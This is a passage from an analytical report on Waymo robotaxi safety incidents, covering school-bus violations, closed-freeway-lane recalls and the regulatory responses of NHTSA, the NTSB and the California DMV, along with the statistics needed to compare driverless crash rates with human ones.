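| 30 October 2025 | Decision to deploy a software fix | Waymo | 38 |
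| 17 November 2025 | The fix reaches the last car | Waymo | 56 |
| 20 November 2025 | Letter to Waymo about 19 violations | Austin school district | 59 |
| 10 December 2025 | Recall filed | Waymo | 79 |
| 23 January 2026 | Separate investigation opens | NTSB | 123 |
| 6 November 2026 | Recall query opens | NHTSA | 410 |

### The Atlanta footage and Waymo's own monitoring

WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast the footage of the Waymo car in September, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car, with no one aboard to supervise it, approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

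When NHTSA opened its evaluation, this was the only incident on its list, and the agency had no complaints or company reports about the behaviour. But because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that other incidents were very likely.

Waymo's field monitoring also detected an event on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. According to Waymo's recall report, which lists it as the first known event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. The event did not lead to a citation. This and the Atlanta incident may have been different events, because the report does not name the city and NHTSA's investigators wrote that the Atlanta car initially stopped.

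In October, Waymo's engineers analysed why its cars were passing school buses at a higher rate and found the cause. Waymo was therefore counting such events itself. Its published chronology does not show when the monitoring first flagged the September event or when in October the analysis began, so it is unclear whether Waymo noticed the problem before the broadcast.

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car waiting for a school bus could then misclassify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the error appeared only when the two parts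 worked together, so each might have passed its own tests.

At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the update. Returning to the previous release might have been quicker, but it would have undone any improvements in the new one.

### Cameras on Austin's school buses

Austin's school district had a much more systematic way to catch violations. It put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) explains how the footage becomes a citation. Software flags a possible violation and sends the video to BusPatrol, the company that runs the system. BusPatrol's staff discard doubtful cases, the district's police review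 the rest, and a citation is mailed to the vehicle's registered owner.

The company that owns a robotaxi can also correct its software. Two rounds of human review should keep false alarms rare. But the cameras can catch only one kind of violation, and a district without them would depend on a bus driver or passer-by to complain.

On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five had occurred after 5 November, when the district says Waymo told it the updates were in place. But the update only began to reach cars that day and didn't reach them all until 17 November, so some or all of the five violations may have involved cars with the old software.

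The district demanded that Waymo suspend its service from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo decided on the recall eight days after that. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused to suspend service at the requested times (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

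Waymo's refusal had some merit, since human drivers had received more than 7,000 citations from the same cameras and would have made some of the trips instead. Waymo also claimed that its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Checking this would require the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's safety chief mentioned thousands of encounters a week across the country but gave no violation rate.

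The district's police said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets individual drivers against a whole fleet, but Waymo's cars share software, so the company can use a single citation to correct all of them.

Waymo also had options short of a complete suspension. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it could have put safety drivers in its cars. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic laws. Waymo could have published such criteria in advance, for example by committing to keep its cars away from school-bus routes after a set number of confirmed violations.

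### Violations after the update

By 1 December, the district had counted 20 citations. In early December, it lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two robotaxis. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings.

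The update may have corrected one cause and left others. In the recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, although the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Waymo may not have received every citation by the time it filed, or some violations may have had different causes. The district's head of transport said that some cars passed a bus without stopping first. This doesn't fit the recall report well, because the defect it describes affected cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off too soon.

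### The NTSB and a wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. The board is independent of NHTSA. It determines the probable cause of an accident or unsafe event and recommends ways to prevent another, but it cannot order a recall or fine a company for ignoring its advice. It can look beyond the vehicle, including at how a company trains its staff and how well regulators supervise that company. It often takes one to two years to publish a final report.

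The board published preliminary findings on the violation of 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane next to it. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, on whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver passed, and the assistant answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

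The November update could not have prevented this, at least not by correcting the logic about obstructing other vehicles. The car had stopped and was uncertain about what it saw, so asking for help was reasonable, but the answer was wrong. Waymo would have to find out why the assistant made the mistake, perhaps because of a poor view of the lights or a badly designed screen. It could also design the software to keep waiting whenever its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. (That would have a cost if the car mistook something else for a stop arm and blocked the road.)

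The board has described the wrong answer but has not yet determined the probable cause, so the title of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates its findings. The board later added another violation, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

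### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. This was almost a year after the update and 340 days after the district had counted its 20th citation. NHTSA had kept the evaluation open in the meantime, and Waymo had until 20 January to answer the agency's December questions. But the public evidence that violations were continuing was already several months old when the query opened.

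NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified took place after 17 November 2025, which is surprising because most of the publicly known Austin violations came before that date. Press reports in November 2026 still gave the district's total as 19, a figure that was a year old. The agency probably knows of incidents that the public does not. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin but withholds both the total and the number of reports from the manufacturer. If the withheld reports include incidents without citations, Waymo's own monitoring may have found violations that no bus camera recorded.

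Even if most of the violations came after the update, that does not prove the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. If there were 20 violations in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 35 school weeks that followed, 60% of them would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about two thirds. That would be an improvement, though probably not an adequate remedy when children are at risk.

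Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. If this is true, it is fairly good evidence of progress. At least six of the Austin violations have known dates between the end of the update and 25 March, a period with roughly 15 school weeks, or 0.4 violations a week. Allowing for the summer holidays, there were about 20 more school weeks before the query opened. If violations had continued at random at the same rate, one would expect eight in that time, and the chance of none would be

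e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. Zero citations in 20 weeks would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one every seven school weeks. The absence of citations also reveals little about cities where buses have no cameras.

NHTSA may therefore conclude from the query that the November 2025 remedy was inadequate, even if the current software works well. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo favours further discussion about how recalls should work for software that changes over time. Waymo has a point, since a separate recall for every small improvement would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit. But if a company corrects the rest of a known defect in routine updates, the public record will still show the first remedy as the one that worked. A simple solution would be to require companies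 to amend the original recall whenever they have to correct the same behaviour again.

### The child in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child, happened on the day the NTSB opened its school-bus investigation. Unlike the Atlanta incident, this was a crash, and Waymo told NHTSA about it the same day. Waymo filed the required written report five days later, and NHTSA immediately opened a preliminary evaluation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

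The NTSB's preliminary findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), come from a school surveillance camera and the car's recordings. At about 8:30 am, the car was driving north at 17 mph, empty after just dropping off a passenger. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and ran into the road behind a large SUV. The car braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

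NHTSA initially described the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB says it was in the queue of cars outside the school. The difference matters because children can be expected to get out of cars queued there in the morning.

Waymo claims that its car hit the girl at under 6 mph and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, a figure from its own peer-reviewed model. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the modelled human started braking about 0.3 seconds after the car did, which is a plausible delay. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes both impact speeds from a company statement, and the NTSB's preliminary findings confirm only the car's initial speed of 17 mph.

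The comparison also assumes that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. With the same braking and delay, a human approaching at 12 mph would have stopped just short of the girl. NHTSA is therefore investigating both how quickly the car reacted and whether it was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

Speed limits are part of that investigation. The car was in a 25 mph school zone when it hit the girl, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The preliminary findings do not include the car's speed in the slower zone, although the car's logs should contain it.

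## Operating limits and the closed-freeway-lane case

A company can remove roads, hours or weather conditions from its vehicles' operational design domain (ODD) before it has a fix, so this is usually the quickest way to keep a failure from recurring while engineers look for the cause. For example, Waymo could have taken its robotaxis off the streets around Austin's schools within a day, without knowing why they were passing stopped school buses.

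The number of failures to expect in a given period is roughly

failures = *E* × (1 − *k*) × *p*

where *E* is the number of times the fleet would meet the dangerous situation, *k* the share of those encounters that the limit prevents, and *p* the probability that a car handles one badly. Better software lowers *p*, and a limit raises *k*. Suppose a fleet would meet 400 freeway closures a week and wrongly enter 5% of them, or 20 a week. A limit that steers the cars away from 90% of closures still leaves two entries a week. To get down to one a year, it would have to avoid 99.9%. Taking all freeways out of the ODD reduces the number to zero at once, because a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway.

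A limit also has drawbacks. Some trips move to city streets, where traffic is slower but there are more pedestrians and junctions, and others go to human drivers. The company stops learning how its software copes with the roads it has stopped using.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect was that, on faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop.

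The weather limits and map updates that Waymo introduced that day were temporary, and it began its recall of 3,791 vehicles without a permanent fix. In its reply, NHTSA recorded the new limits as an "interim remedy" and told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the final remedy.

Weather is harder to exclude than a type of road, because someone has to decide how much rain is too much before any street floods. Suppose one heavy storm in 50 floods a road that the cars use. Suspending service in every heavy storm would mean 49 unnecessary suspensions for each useful one, while waiting for the first report of flooding would leave cars on the road as the water rose. Waymo was apparently too lenient at first. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its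 cars were entering flooded streets.

### California's permits and the powers behind them

US federal law does not require a company to get its driving software approved before starting a service, but California does. Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the current regulations, nobody may operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the state permits.

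Companies test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy commercially. The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require a safety case and 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit to test without one.

50,000 miles is a low threshold for detecting rare errors. Waymo's fleet was driving that far about every four hours in late 2025. A company that made no dangerous mistakes in 50,000 miles could still have a true rate as high as one every 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

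The California DMV also has to approve the ODD. It relies on the company's description of its safety case and on operating data, which companies now have to send monthly or quarterly. It dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route after they objected that the list would be too hard to maintain. The DMV approved an expansion of Waymo's ODD on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, in which Waymo asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area.

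The 2026 rules also give officials several ways to act after they have granted a permit.

| Power | Who uses it | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted restriction | DMV | When public safety requires it | Limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather |
| Notice of AV Noncompliance | Police | A self-driving vehicle commits a moving violation | A formal notice to the company |
| Emergency geofencing | Local emergency officials | An emergency in a particular area | The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter |
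| Request for information | DMV | An incident on a public road | The company must answer specific questions |

Targeted restrictions are useful because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole service over one fault. California did so in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Under the new rules, it can ban vehicles from only the roads or weather in which the fault is dangerous.

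The police notices also cover violations without a crash. Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks* reports that officers could issue them from 1 July 2026. Companies have to pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases. Repeated violations can lead to limits on the fleet or loss of the permit. But officers can only issue a notice if they know about the violation, and a robotaxi that enters an empty closed lane at night may have no witnesses.

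### Thirteen cars in the wrong lanes

Waymo began offering riders freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of what went wrong the following spring.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

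On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered active construction lanes. Waymo must have either lifted its April restriction in the Bay Area by then or never applied it there. Elliot Slade, travelling home to San Francisco that month, told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up among the construction signs while police chased it. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

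The Bay Area entries were a different kind of error from those in Phoenix. Waymo attributes them to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A list of planned closures might have kept the Phoenix cars off the ramps, but it would do much less to stop a car from driving through a line of cones to avoid another hazard.

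The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles a week later. The new software, which began to reach cars on 16 June, made three changes:

- it was better at recognising construction zones
- it gave them more priority over other freeway hazards
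- it slowed the car when the car might already be in one

Waymo also changed its procedures to better identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more once a car had entered one. According to the amended filing, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on 29 July, so the first month may have been a limited phase without ordinary riders.

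### Eleven more in the autumn

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing on closed lanes covers 11 entries, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Waymo recorded no collisions or injuries, but the danger was still serious because a road crew working behind cones does not expect traffic at freeway speed. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes warnings from unions and road workers' associations that crews often prevent accidents by making eye contact with drivers, which they cannot do with a driverless car.

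On 6 November, a robotaxi on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The same day, Waymo changed its operating limits so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through sections of freeway that road crews had coned off.

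The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and announced the restriction on 17 November. Waymo may not operate or test driverless vehicles on any California freeway, but it can still use surface streets. The department called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

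Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, the three outside California being Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause outside California is voluntary, so Waymo can decide when to end it, although NHTSA would probably object if the cars returned before the recall had a remedy.

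| Date in 2026 | What happened | Driverless freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted after the committee's review |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area | Restricted again from 19 May |
| 16 to 29 June | The software update reaches the fleet | Begins to resume on 25 June |
| Late July | Waymo announces its return to freeways | Open |
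| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes | Open |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break, and Waymo tightens its limits | Open, with less exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes | Open, with less exposure to closures |
| 11 November | The DMV restricts Waymo's permits | Barred in California |
| 17 November | The order becomes public | Waymo confirms a pause in its other markets |
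| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles | Closed, with no software remedy yet |

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the software, and the recall's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

### When the cars entered Highway 101

One of the two incidents that the DMV cited is hard to date. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates this to 5 November, and Rivers also puts it a day before the traffic break. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions only one car on 5 November, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three entered on separate occasions.

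According to Rivers's and Infobae's summaries of Waymo's recall filing, three entries happened on 9 November and the other eight within a range of dates. The three cars near Burlingame were therefore probably those of 9 November. It would also be odd for the DMV's 11 November order to leave out three entries from two days earlier. The 5 November date may belong to a separate entry, which would help explain why Waymo tightened its limits the next day. However, neither summary identifies the road, and the earlier eight entries could include a group of three, so 5 November remains possible for the Burlingame cars.

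If the cars entered the closed lane on 9 November, the DMV acted within two days, after seeing Waymo's own restriction fail, but if they entered on 5 November, the DMV took six days to act.

### Why the remedy and the restriction did not hold

Waymo has not published enough to explain the recurrence fully. The cause field on the June recall form is blank. The description of the defect uses "and/or", so it is unclear whether the May cars recognised the construction zone but misjudged its importance, or never recognised it. For the autumn entries, The Straits Times quotes only Waymo's reference to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving.

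The June update might have corrected the errors of April and May without covering some other arrangement of cones, signs and traffic. A later software release might also have weakened it, as a release in August 2025 had caused the school-bus violations. More generally, according to Infobae, these cars use detailed maps made in advance, and a sudden closure makes the map wrong, so the software has to rely on its reading of displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures.

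It is hard to tell from the raw counts whether the update helped. Waymo's cars made 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Between the two periods, Waymo extended freeway service to Austin and its fleet grew, so the rate per closure may well have fallen. The autumn count also starts more than three months after the cars began to return. There may have been no entries before October, or Waymo's review may not have gone back any further.

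The restriction of 6 November is easier to assess, because it left the freeways open to the cars. It could work only if Waymo knew in advance where the closures would be, and Waymo might not know about a closure that crews set up at short notice. The cars then had to recognise such closures themselves, which they had previously failed to do.

However, three entries in the next three days do not prove that the restriction was useless, because entries are not independent. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on just two days, as one would expect from cars that share software and meet the same roadworks. If entries were independent, the eight in the previous 37 days would imply an average of 0.65 in three days and about a 3% chance of three or more. But if the three cars of 9 November all failed at one closure, that is one failure of the restriction. Even if the restriction had halved the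 danger, the chance of at least one such failure in three days would still have been 28%, assuming that the eight earlier entries were separate.

Because of this clustering, a much simpler limit might have helped. Once one car has entered a closed lane, the company could keep all its other cars off that stretch of road until someone has checked it. If each day's cars entered the same closure one after another, this would have reduced the 13 spring entries to three. The limit would fail if several cars arrived together, or if the first car did not detect that it was in a closed lane and nobody told the company.

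### What Waymo has to show

The DMV's order has no end date. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The DMV will then review the corrective measures and keep the restriction in place if it finds them deficient. The DMV has not published a pass mark, such as a number of closures that the cars must handle without error.

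Such evidence is slow to collect while the driverless cars are off the freeway. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but probably with far fewer cars than the 3,871 in the June recall. If it uses 100, and each drives as much on freeways as the driverless cars did, together they would enter a closed lane about once every 16 weeks at the spring rate. They would have to go roughly 11 months without an entry before Waymo could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

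Waymo can shorten this considerably by sending test cars to closures, building closures on a test track, and replaying the autumn entries in simulation with the new software. The June remedy presumably passed similar tests, so the DMV should ask for tests on closures that Waymo's engineers did not choose.

### The recall over police hand signals

On 19 November, Waymo also filed a recall for the fault that made a robotaxi forget a police officer's stop signal once traffic hid the officer. It covers the same 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and includes both the fifth and the sixth generation of Waymo's system. (The June recall had covered only the fifth.)

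The collision happened on 8 May, and Waymo sent out the corrected software between mid-September and 6 November, about four to six months later, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. The article attributes the late filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

An operating limit would have helped little during those months. Waymo could have kept its cars away from stadiums on match days, when police often direct traffic there, but officers also direct traffic after crashes and power cuts, which nobody can map in advance. Waymo could have excluded every such intersection only by taking its cars off city streets altogether, a drastic response to one known collision. It could still have programmed the cars to contact a remote assistant before moving off whenever they lost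 sight of an officer, at the risk of blocking an intersection while they waited.

### In-use regulation in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national system with powers similar to California's. The government will authorise a vehicle to drive itself in specified locations and circumstances, and the transport secretary will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulators will also be able to fine a company and order it to correct a problem.

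The Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to look into traffic infractions as well as crashes. A manufacturer could therefore face an investigation if its car drove into a closed motorway lane, even if the car hit nothing.

These powers are mostly not yet in use. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the authorisation scheme depends on detailed regulations, and the government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It planned to let companies run small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme for passenger services.

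## Crash statistics and what mileage can show

A regulator can ban a fleet from freeways without knowing whether the fleet is safer overall than the drivers it replaces. Measuring that requires comparing the fleet's crashes per mile with the human rate. The comparison matters most for deaths, but they are so rare that even a record of no deaths is weak evidence of safety until a fleet has driven a very long way.

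### How many miles without a death

Suppose that deaths occur at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is

*P*(0) = e^(−*rn*)

To rule out a rate of *r* or higher at 95% confidence, a fleet has to drive so far that a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate:

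e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

When the report came out, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It was adding more than 4 million a week, according to the trade newsletter EVwire, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

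The 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving the cars. With one death, the condition becomes (1 + *rn*)e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, which takes 435 million miles, and with two deaths it takes 578 million. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

The required mileage also depends on the death rate used as the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.34 in 2022. Using the 2022 figure would reduce the requirement to 224 million miles.

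A record with no deaths sets only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², and that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to collect it. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years. By their method, showing that a fleet is 20% safer than people would take roughly 5 billion miles. Large differences take far fewer miles to establish. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 75% chance of completing 435 million miles with no more than one death.

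### What the calculation assumes

The zero-event calculation assumes that the risk per mile is constant, that the software does not change, and that the roads already driven represent those to come. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), calls this assuming "invariance" in both the system and its use. Robotaxis tend to violate all three assumptions.

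Suppose a company releases new software every six weeks and drives 4 million miles a week. Each version then covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the company can rule out only death rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate. Pooling the miles of all versions gives a much stronger result, but it describes an average of past software, and the newest version could be worse. Waymo replies that researchers also pool several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles would make the statistics weaker. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to release the next version.

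Changes in where and when the cars drive can be just as important. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary weather and 10 in heavy rain. If 1% of its miles are in heavy rain, the overall rate is about 0.6, well below the human rate. If the company expands to a wetter city and the share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 1.45, even though the software hasn't changed. Similarly, Waymo's 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about freeways, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

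Shared software also makes errors less independent than a Poisson process requires, so the true uncertainty is greater than the formula suggests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car has driven far, its developer knows something about its safety from simulation, track tests and analysis of the design. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the driving record. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, then gives more weight to the rates that best fit the record. But nobody can justify a complete set of probabilities, and a convenient prior could make a car look safer than it is.

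Conservative Bayesian inference requires the developer to specify much less about their prior beliefs. For example, the developer might claim only 90% confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the rate for human drivers. Many priors are compatible with that claim, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, credits the method to colleagues at City, University of London, who developed it in response to the RAND study.

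If nobody has died, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate, and the other 10% just above the human rate. After *n* miles, the confidence that the car is no worse than a human is then

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*hn*)]

where *θ* is the developer's initial confidence (0.9), *h* is the human death rate and *ε* is a tenth of it. The result reaches 95% after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the developer's initial confidence is only 50%, it takes 300 million miles, slightly more than the calculation without a prior. The saving therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence. If a simulator left out a dangerous situation, the 90% was too high to begin with, and the formula cannot correct it.

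A single death also lowers the method's confidence too sharply. The method needs some lower limit on the death rate once a death has occurred, so suppose the developer adds that no car could have less than a thousandth of the human rate. One death in the 76 million miles would then reduce the confidence from 95% to about 2%. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lower limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death appears to refute the developer's claim. But human drivers would also have caused about one death over that distance, so a drop to 2% is hard to defend. Popov calls the method "brittle" for this reason.

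Popov prefers a model that estimates a separate accident rate for each set of driving conditions and tracks how often the cars encounter each set. The model's predicted risk can rise after a period with no accidents if the cars have started to drive more in conditions where they have little experience. A single overall rate would miss this increase. The comparison uses a toy example with five cars and 500 miles, and Popov helped develop the preferred model. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the conservative method than of how well the preferred model works on real fleets.

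### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo cites for its safety record is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, using the same basic method but without new peer review.

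Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files with NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 30% of their driving downtown, their average is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

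A comparison between robotaxis and human drivers also has to count crashes the same way for both. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A robotaxi company counts its own cars, so the fair benchmark is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the national rates were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the crash rate as the benchmark would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

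The table shows Waymo's results up to June 2026. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's published counts as if the human rate were known exactly, so they understate the uncertainty.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) | Miles without an event to rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) | 0.8 million |
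| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) | 14 million |
| Death (RAND's national rate) | 0.011 | 3 | Not published separately | Unknown | 275 million |

The last column shows why injury results become clear long before fatality results. Human drivers have about 350 injury crashes for every death, so a fleet can provide the same amount of evidence about injuries with far less driving. The injury figures cannot replace a count of deaths, however, because deaths may not fall by as much as injuries. A fleet that seldom speeds and never drives drunk will probably avoid many fatal crashes, but a system could also prevent minor collisions and still make an occasional error at high speed.

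The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which made up almost half of its injury crashes. One likely reason for the smaller reduction is that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

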